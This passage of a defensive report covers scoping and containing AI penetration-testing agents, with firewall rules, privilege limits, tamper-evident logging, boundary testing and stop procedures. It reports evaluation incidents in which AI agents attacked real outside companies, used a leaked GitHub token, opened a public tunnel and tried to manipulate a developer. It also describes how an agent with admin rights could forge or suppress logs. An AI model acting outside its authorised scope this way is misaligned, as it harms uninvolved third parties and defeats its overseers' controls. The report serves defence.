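| Model turns between the reminder and the action | Share of replays that stopped |
|---|---|
| 0 | 90% |
| 1 | 55% |
| 2 | 45% |
| 3 | 40% |
| No reminder | 0% |

A penetration test can run for hundreds of turns, so a scope statement at the start may have little influence by the end. Repeating it before each action would probably help, though even the most recent reminder failed in a tenth of replays. These percentages come from edited transcripts of a run that had already gone wrong, so they don't predict how often a new test would stay in scope.

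Models differed in their willingness to attack the company with the matching name. When Anthropic replayed the moment at which Opus 4.7 found the company's site, Opus 4.7 held back about 17% of the time and Claude Mythos 5.1 about 82%. Irregular argues that the attack shows nothing notable about any particular model, because most leading models could exploit such a poorly protected site. They may have the skill, but that doesn't explain the difference in willingness.

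### A test with the internet switched on

The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) disclosed in August 2026 that agents in one of its evaluations had also targeted real people and organisations. iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test* reports that the evaluation ran seven models on two cyber ranges (simulated corporate networks) from July 25 to 28. AISI found 19 unsanctioned actions in 10 of 122 runs. Mythos 5 took 17 of them and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took two.

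AISI had given the agents internet access so that they could download tools, as a human attacker would. It had also disabled GPT-5.6 Sol's cyber classifiers, which detect and block hacking requests. AISI's prompt named the networks in scope and several systems out of scope. But OpenAI notes that the prompt didn't explain how the agents could use the internet, and AISI considers this omission a possible cause.

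OpenAI describes two cases involving GPT-5.6 Sol. In one, the model found a GitHub access token that another developer's agent had left in public and used it to look for a way into the range. It also registered accounts with outside network services. In the other, it used a public tunnelling service to expose a server containing attack code meant for the range. The set-up didn't work, and there is no evidence that any outside system contacted the server. iTnews reports that Mythos 5 tried to manipulate a real software developer.

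According to AISI's technical report, quoted in *Incident Report* (Willison, 2026), the attempts failed and no real-world harm is known. AISI's security monitoring detected unusual data transfers on July 28, and staff contained the activity within about an hour.

These runs weaken a conclusion Anthropic reached in July, that Claude would probably have stayed off the internet if the prompt had clearly stated the scope. AISI's prompt named the permitted networks, and Mythos 5 still acted outside them. But AISI's prompt left internet use unclear, so a clearer one might have kept the model in scope.

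Anthropic later built simulated exercises whose only solution lay outside the stated scope. Mythos 5 took at least one severely harmful action in 82% of runs, compared with 31% for Claude Opus 5 and 33% for Mythos 5.1. The software running the exercises was designed to actively provoke bad behaviour, so the rates are probably higher than a fixed test would produce. The results still give clients little reason to rely on a written scope alone, even with newer models.

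### Why these figures are not a breach rate

Anthropic's July review found unauthorised access in

6 ÷ 141,006 ≈ 0.004% of runs,

or about one in 23,500. AISI found unsanctioned actions in 10 of 122 runs, or 8.2%, which is roughly 1,900 times as high. Neither figure is the probability that an agent will leave its scope during a client's test.

Anthropic counted runs in which an agent gained access to an outside system, while AISI also counted failed attempts and preparations. Anthropic's total includes every run it reviewed in which Claude could have reached the internet, though many of those runs may have given the agent no reason to attack anything outside. Anthropic doesn't say how many runs used the scenario with the matching company name. If there were 400, for example, the four attacks would give a rate of 1% for that scenario.

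The 0.004% figure also depends on a search that missed some transcripts. Adding the January run to the numerator wouldn't correct the figure, because that run wasn't among the original 141,006. Anthropic has since scanned about 481 million transcripts and found no further cases of similar severity, but most of those transcripts didn't come from penetration tests, so they don't provide a useful denominator either.

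A client's test also differs from these exercises because the agent has permission to attack real systems, and forbidden systems may be on the same network. The test may last two weeks, while the seven runs in Anthropic's four incidents each involved roughly 10 to 34 hours of active work. But a client can give the agent targets that stay available and a working way to stop, which some of these runs lacked.

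Commercial agents may run with more safeguards than the agents in these evaluations. Anthropic says that the safeguards on its released models would have blocked the behaviour in the incidents it first reported. But when it tested its cyber classifiers on three of the transcripts, they triggered within the first 7,000 tokens, probably because the instructions described an attack. A classifier that reacts this way would also stop an authorised penetration test. A testing company might therefore need a model with relaxed classifiers, which would make a commercial test more like these evaluations.

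Disclosure is also selective. Anthropic has published the transcript of the PyPI incident but not those of the other incidents. According to The Record, Irregular hasn't said how many incidents there were in total. The two affected organisations that Anthropic had reached by July hadn't noticed the intrusions. All the 2026 cases described here come from model evaluations, so they don't show how often commercial testing agents leave their scope. A testing company may also have less reason than an AI developer to look for such cases or publish them.

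### Which restriction would have prevented the harm

In the table, AC-4 means a correct and enforced rule about network traffic, and AC-6 means a limit on the functions and credentials available to the agent.

| Case | Restriction absent or wrong | Would AC-4 have prevented the harm? | Would AC-6 have prevented it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| University test | No reported network limit | There was no harm to prevent | There was no harm to prevent |
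| Opus 4.7 and the real company | Open network path, no written scope | Yes, by blocking the internet | Perhaps, by limiting attack tools to the listed addresses |
| Mythos 5 and PyPI | Open network path, a credential that gave internet access, no limit on publishing | Yes | Probably, by removing that credential or the ability to publish |
| Research model | Open path through the target machines, no written scope | Yes, if the rule covered the targets | Perhaps, by limiting attack tools to the listed addresses |
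| Early Opus 4.6 | Open network path, no rule on found credentials, no written scope | Yes | Partly, by refusing logins with found passwords |
| AISI's runs | Broad internet access, unclear rules for its use, no effective limit on accounts or found credentials | No known harm; a narrow allowlist would have blocked some actions | No known harm; a function gate could have refused new accounts and found tokens |

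AC-4 would have been the strongest protection in the four Anthropic incidents, because each attack needed a route to the internet. But a correct policy wouldn't have been enough on its own, since the exercises were already meant to have no internet access. The network didn't enforce that rule, and neither company noticed, although a connection test before the runs could have revealed the problem.

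AISI's network allowed internet access by design, so the weakness was in the policy. EDRM's *Recent AI Evaluation Incidents Expose Gaps in Containment, Configuration, and Evidence* (2026) reports a similar cause in an evaluation of Moonshot AI's model Kimi K3, which acted outside its test because the allowlist was too permissive.

A narrower list might not have stopped everything at AISI. If the agents needed GitHub to download tools, an address rule that permitted GitHub would also have let GPT-5.6 Sol use the token there. AISI could have copied the tools to a local server and blocked access to GitHub. Irregular argues that some evaluations need controlled internet access to be realistic, because real attackers have it. The client can usually prepare the tools beforehand for a test of internal web applications, such as those in the invented network.

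AC-6 offers less protection to outside companies. An agent that exploits a flaw in a company's server gains whatever rights that server gives it, even if the tester granted it few. Limits on the agent's tools can reduce the chance of such an attack, provided the agent has no general command line.

The research model could reach the internet through its target machines, a gap that a client might overlook even with a strict firewall around the jump host. To close this gap in the invented network, the client would also need to block internet access from the 38 permitted web-test hosts.

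## Logging, stopping and testing the restrictions

A client that bans internet access from its web-test hosts still has to check that the firewall enforces the ban. The exercises in which Claude models broke into outside companies were also meant to have no internet access, but nobody had checked whether they did. The client can try forbidden requests before the test and compare records during it. It also needs to know that it can stop the agent if a restriction turns out to be wrong.

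### Reviewing privileges and logging their use

AC-6(7), which NIST titles "Review of User Privileges", requires an organisation to choose which roles' privileges to review and how often, and to remove any privileges that are no longer needed. Quarterly reviews may suit employees, but a two-week test could start and end between them. The client in our example should review the agent's privileges just before the test, whenever the scope changes, and on the last day.

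The reviewer can compare the privileges the client granted with those the agent used. If the client granted 26 privileges for the 12 attack paths against the shop application and the agent used four, the reviewer can ask whether the agent still needs the other 22. The log can't show whether it does, because the agent may not have tried some paths yet. The list of grants also omits privileges the agent gained by itself, for example by finding an administrator password, so the reviewer has to add those from the test record.

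Under AC-6(9), "Log Use of Privileged Functions", the organisation logs each use of functions such as creating an account or changing a firewall rule. An entry from the agent's account should raise an alarm on the jump host, but on a web-test host it may be a legitimate finding.

AC-6(9) doesn't cover most of what a testing agent does. For example, copying the whole customer table may require only ordinary read access. The client therefore also needs a record of ordinary requests, including those the harness or firewall refused.

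### What a record should contain

The function gate in the earlier example refused a login because the agent had tried the same account 20 minutes before. A useful record of that refusal might look like this:

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Time | 14:20:07 |
| Identity | The testing agent, and the tester who started it |
| Request | Log in to the shop application as "admin" |
| Rule | One attempt per account per hour |
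| Decision | Refuse |
| Result | The harness sent nothing to the shop |

AU-3, the control on the content of audit records, covers most of these fields. The rule behind each decision is optional extra information under AU-3(1), but worth logging because a correct decision can result from the wrong rule. If the gate refused a payroll login only because of the hourly limit, it would permit the same login an hour later.

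The log format that dos Santos proposes also has fields for the agent's hypothesis, the tool, the signed grant and a fingerprint of the evidence. The hypothesis is the model's own explanation for the action. It can help an investigator, but it isn't proof, and Anthropic had to withdraw claims it had based on its models' written reasoning.

The client should keep the log where the agent can't write to it. AU-9(2) calls for storage on a physically separate system, which in the invented network is the log collector. The harness may add records there but not change or delete them. This protects records only after they reach the collector, so an agent with administrator rights on the jump host could still stop the harness from sending records or send false ones.

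To detect missing or false records, the client can compare the harness's records with logs from other machines, as AU-6(3) requires. Suppose the harness records 400 requests to the shop in an hour and the shop's web server records 430 from the jump host. Somebody has to find out whether the extra 30 are redirects that a tool followed automatically or requests from a program on the jump host that is bypassing the gate. The targets should also send their logs to another machine as they write them, because an agent that takes over a web-test host could alter the logs stored there.

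TechRadar's *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*, an opinion article by a co-founder of the security company Mitiga, also recommends relying on the receiving system's log and treating an agent's account of itself as only a claim. It warns that many companies delete logs after 90 days. In one 2026 incident, OpenAI notified Australia 84 days after the breach, and in another, Google took about four months to confirm that its Gemini model had breached three companies. A client that deletes its logs 90 days after a test could lose the evidence before anyone asks for it.

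### An assurance framework for testing harnesses

The log format belongs to a framework that dos Santos published in September 2026. It starts from three concerns that benchmarks of attacking skill don't measure: whether the findings are true, whether the agent stayed within its authorisation, and whether anyone can establish afterwards what it did. From these, dos Santos derives five properties that the harness should enforce in code:

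- **Evidence grounding:** every claim in the report cites raw evidence, and a check outside the model accepts it.
- **Non-destructive claim reduction:** the harness cuts an exaggerated finding down to what the evidence supports but doesn't delete it.
- **Computed severity:** a fixed formula rates each finding by the damage the agent demonstrated, and the report gives the potential damage separately.
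- **Enforced authorisation:** the agent can't exceed a signed grant.
- **Tamper-evident accountability:** later changes to the log are detectable.

Computed severity is useful to a client that forbids deletion, since obeying the rules doesn't make a weakness look minor. If an agent proves it could read the orders table and stops there, its demonstrated score is lower than if it had altered the table, but the report still includes the worst case.

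The harness enforces authorisation by checking each action against the signed grant described earlier. In the current version, the signer and the harness share one secret key, so a testing company that holds the key could sign its own permission. Dos Santos recommends instead that the client sign with a private key and the harness hold only the matching public key, which can check signatures but not make them.

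For the log, the harness calculates a hash of each record, a short fingerprint that changes if the record does. Each hash also depends on the one before it:

*h*ᵢ = *H*(*r*ᵢ ‖ *h*ᵢ₋₁),

where *r*ᵢ is the *i*th record, *H* is the hash function and ‖ means that the two are joined end to end. If someone alters the fifth record, its hash no longer matches, and neither do the later ones. But someone who can rewrite the whole log can also recalculate every hash. To prevent this, the harness has to send the latest hash regularly to a place the rewriter can't change, which dos Santos calls external anchoring. With hourly anchoring, someone could still rewrite up to the last hour of records.

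The log checks in NeuroSploit, dos Santos's own harness, detected altered, removed and reordered records, but the harness doesn't yet have external anchoring. Because of this gap and the unauthorised scan described earlier, dos Santos rated authorisation and accountability as only partly achieved.

An archived run against a public practice website produced 27 findings in 3.55 hours, but it used no signed grant and kept no audit log. In separate runs against a similar site that is known to accept database commands, the harness reported nothing because no agent produced the repeatable evidence its rule requires. No published run has yet had all five properties working together, so clients can better use the framework as a list of tests to ask for than as evidence that any product passes them.

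### Trying the boundary before the test

A log without violations may mean that the restrictions worked or that the agent never tested them. The client should therefore test the restrictions by making forbidden requests before the agent starts. It should also make permitted requests, because a firewall that blocks everything would pass a test that used only forbidden ones.

| Check | Expected result |
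|---|---|
| Connect from the jump host to the 38 targets, the model gateway and the log collector | Succeeds |
| Connect from the jump host to payroll, the supplier's hosts and the internet | Fails, and the firewall logs a refusal |
| Make the same forbidden connections from each web-test host | Fails, and the enforcing device logs a refusal |
| Send the function gate a call to delete data | The gate refuses and logs the rule |
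| Delete a record from the log collector with the agent's account | Fails |
| Log in with a decoy payroll password | An alarm reaches someone who can stop the test |

A failed connection doesn't by itself show that the restriction works, since the payroll host might have been switched off at the time. The client should also check the firewall log for the matching refusal.

InsiderLLM's *Stop Your Local Agent Calling Out*, a practitioner's guide, shows why tests should include both forbidden and permitted requests. The author tried several ways to cut off an agent's network access on Linux. One setting that was supposed to block the network let everything through without an error, which only a forbidden request would have revealed. A firewall rule aimed at the agent's account also refused the last packets of other users' connections, and only a permitted request would have revealed that problem.

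The forbidden requests have to start from every machine the agent might use. In the invented network, those are the jump host, the 38 targets, the gateway and the collector, or 41 machines. Each should fail to reach the 562 client hosts outside the scope, which makes

41 × 562 = 23,042 routes.

(If the client leaves the ten routes to the two shared servers open, it must allow for them in the count and test from those servers as well.) At 100 attempts a second, a script can try one port on every route in about four minutes. Trying all 65,535 TCP ports would take nearly six months, so the client has to try only a selection of ports and also read the firewall's rules.

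Decoys, often called canaries, can detect a route that these checks missed. The client could set up a fake payroll host that no employee uses, so any contact with it is suspicious, or leave a fake payroll password on a web-test host. Reading the password would be normal for a testing agent, but trying to log in with it would break the rule about payroll accounts. A decoy doesn't block anything, and an agent that goes straight to a real payroll host won't set it off.

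### What a series of clean trials proves

A firewall normally treats the same packet the same way each time until somebody changes its rules. An agent may behave differently on every run, so the client has to estimate how often it breaks a rule. Suppose the client runs the agent 300 times in a copy of its network and finds no violation. If the trials are independent and each has the same probability *p* of a violation, the chance of 300 clean trials is (1 − *p*)³⁰⁰. Setting this equal to 5% gives

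(1 − *p*)³⁰⁰ = 0.05, so *p* ≈ 0.0099, or about 1%.

If all 300 trials are clean, the 95% upper bound on the true failure rate is about 1%, which is roughly 3 divided by the number of trials. If the true rate were higher, fewer than 5% of such series would be entirely clean. The true rate may be far below 1%, but 300 clean trials can't establish that.

A rate of 1% a run is less reassuring over a whole programme of tests. The chance of at least one violation in 50 runs is

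1 − 0.99⁵⁰ ≈ 0.39, or 39%.

To get that figure down to 5% by the same method, the client would need about 2,900 clean trials.

The calculation also depends on the trials being independent. Suppose the 300 trials consist of 30 starting situations, each repeated ten times, and the agent does much the same thing each time it faces the same situation. The client then has closer to 30 independent trials than 300, and the upper bound rises to about 9.5%.

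A new model or a changed network weakens the inference further, because the trials tested only one combination of model, instructions, harness and network. Models differed widely in Anthropic's replays, so results for one are weak evidence about another. A new server can add a route or a password that no trial included. The client should ask the vendor to keep the same model version throughout the test. The client can quickly repeat the route checks after every firewall change, but 300 agent runs may take weeks.

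Counting blocked attempts separately from breaches lets the client estimate both how often the agent tries to leave the scope and how well the restrictions hold. If the agent tried to leave the scope in only ten of the 300 runs and the firewall stopped it each time, the runs tested the firewall against this agent only ten times.

### What a stop order has to reach

Ending the harness stops the model from proposing anything that will run. It doesn't cancel the agent's access or undo its changes.

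| Step | What may remain if the client skips it |
|---|---|
| End the harness, its tools and any helper agents | A port scan keeps running, or a helper carries on with its own task |
| Revoke the agent's tokens and change the passwords it found | Another process can log in with a copy |
| Close open sessions | A database connection opened before the password change may still work |
| Remove programs, accounts and changed settings | A scheduled program starts again, or an intruder finds a new administrator account |

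Blocking the jump host at the firewall is a quick first step, but it doesn't stop a program that the agent has left on a web-test host. ExecutiveGov's *NIST Identifies AI Incident Response and Security Gaps* reports a similar concern from a May 2026 NIST workshop, where participants noted that isolating one host may not contain an agent with access to many services. The invented client also needs a firewall rule that it can switch on to cut off the 38 targets.

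The client can revoke only the credentials it knows about. In slides for the same workshop, Saul (2026), who manages Amazon Web Services' incident response team, advises organisations to list an AI system's roles, keys, service accounts and delegation tokens before anything goes wrong. For a testing agent, the list has to grow during the test as the agent finds passwords.

Before cleaning up, the client should copy the logs and any altered files, because the clean-up may destroy evidence. It also shouldn't rely on the agent's own list of changes. Rebuilding a web-test host from a clean copy is safer, though this may also restore the weakness that let the agent in.

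Someone needs the authority to stop the agent. IT Brew's *Why an AI ‘kill switch’ is complicated* asks whether that should be the vendor or the company's chief information officer. In a penetration test, the client should be able to cut off the agent without waiting for the testing company, and the rules of engagement should name the people on both sides who may do so. Software can also stop the test when a decoy raises an alarm, and it should do so when logging fails, a case NIST covers in AU-5(4).

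The client can practise this beforehand. Tsipursky, in *Broadband's AI Safety Test Must Start With a Failed Stop Command*, describes a drill in which an agent makes several harmless simulated changes while others wait in a queue. An employee withdraws permission halfway through. Someone then checks independently whether the queued changes stopped, the credentials became invalid, the delegated tasks ended and the logs recorded it all. Homeland Security News Wire's *Organizations Need to Prove That Their AI Agents Can Shut Down* adds that agents that will work together should also be tested together. A client that drills only one agent could miss a helper agent that doesn't receive the stop order.

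### The October 2026 practices

Official guidance on stopping and restarting agents is new. On October 16, 2026, three US agencies, NIST, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), published *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training*. It lists ten voluntary practices for preventing and handling incidents with AI agents. They are primarily for organisations that train or evaluate highly capable agents on long tasks with little supervision, but the agencies note that the practices may also apply to companies that deploy such agents.

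Several of the recommendations match the restrictions in the invented network. Operators should limit an agent's access to what its tasks need, use a strict allowlist "where possible", and send any network traffic the agent needs through a monitored gateway. They should also expect agents to find and exploit misconfigurations frequently. A firewall that logs every connection can monitor port scans, which a web proxy can't carry.

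NIST, NSA and CISA recommend that both people and AI systems attack the controls before anyone relies on them. They don't recommend using AI systems for this where an action outside the scope could harm critical systems. The example client should therefore use scripts for its first checks of the payroll boundary, and let an agent attack that boundary only in a copy of the network.

After an incident, operators should verify containment before they restart anything. According to the National Law Review, this includes rebuilding from verified copies and confirming that the monitors, logs, allowlists, permission limits and shutdown mechanisms all work. Operators should also check that the strengthened controls would have caught the incident, for example by replaying it. They then document the decision to restart and the risk they have accepted. For the invented client, a replay could send the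 same sequence of requests from the same web-test host to confirm that the new rule refuses them. An agent could still find a different route.

The agencies' definition of an incident is narrower than a client needs. It covers significant "uninstructed" actions that compromise an operator's restrictions, but it treats actions caused by prompt injection as instructed. If planted text on the shop application led the agent to attack the supplier's hosts, the attack would fall outside the definition, although it would harm the supplier as much as an uninstructed one. The client's stop rule should therefore apply regardless of what caused the agent's actions.

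TechRadar's article makes the broader criticism that the practices weren't written for the outside parties affected. It counts roughly 30 cases that four AI companies disclosed between July and October 2026. About half reached an outside party, and none of those parties was training or evaluating an agent at the time. TechRadar also objects that the layers to be monitored don't include identities and access tokens, which agents use to act on other companies' systems.

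Under the practices, operators should set up a channel for reports from affected third parties and notify those whose systems an agent has compromised. But these measures help outsiders only after an intrusion, which they may have to detect themselves. CISA's separate guidance for organisations that adopt agents recommends restricted access and continuous monitoring. That guidance fits the invented client better, but it doesn't help a company that has no agent of its own.

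The supplier in the invented network is such an outsider. Before the test starts, the client can give the supplier the dates, the jump host's address and the phone number of someone who can stop the agent. It can also give the supplier the addresses of the 38 permitted hosts, because an attack after a pivot would come from one of them.
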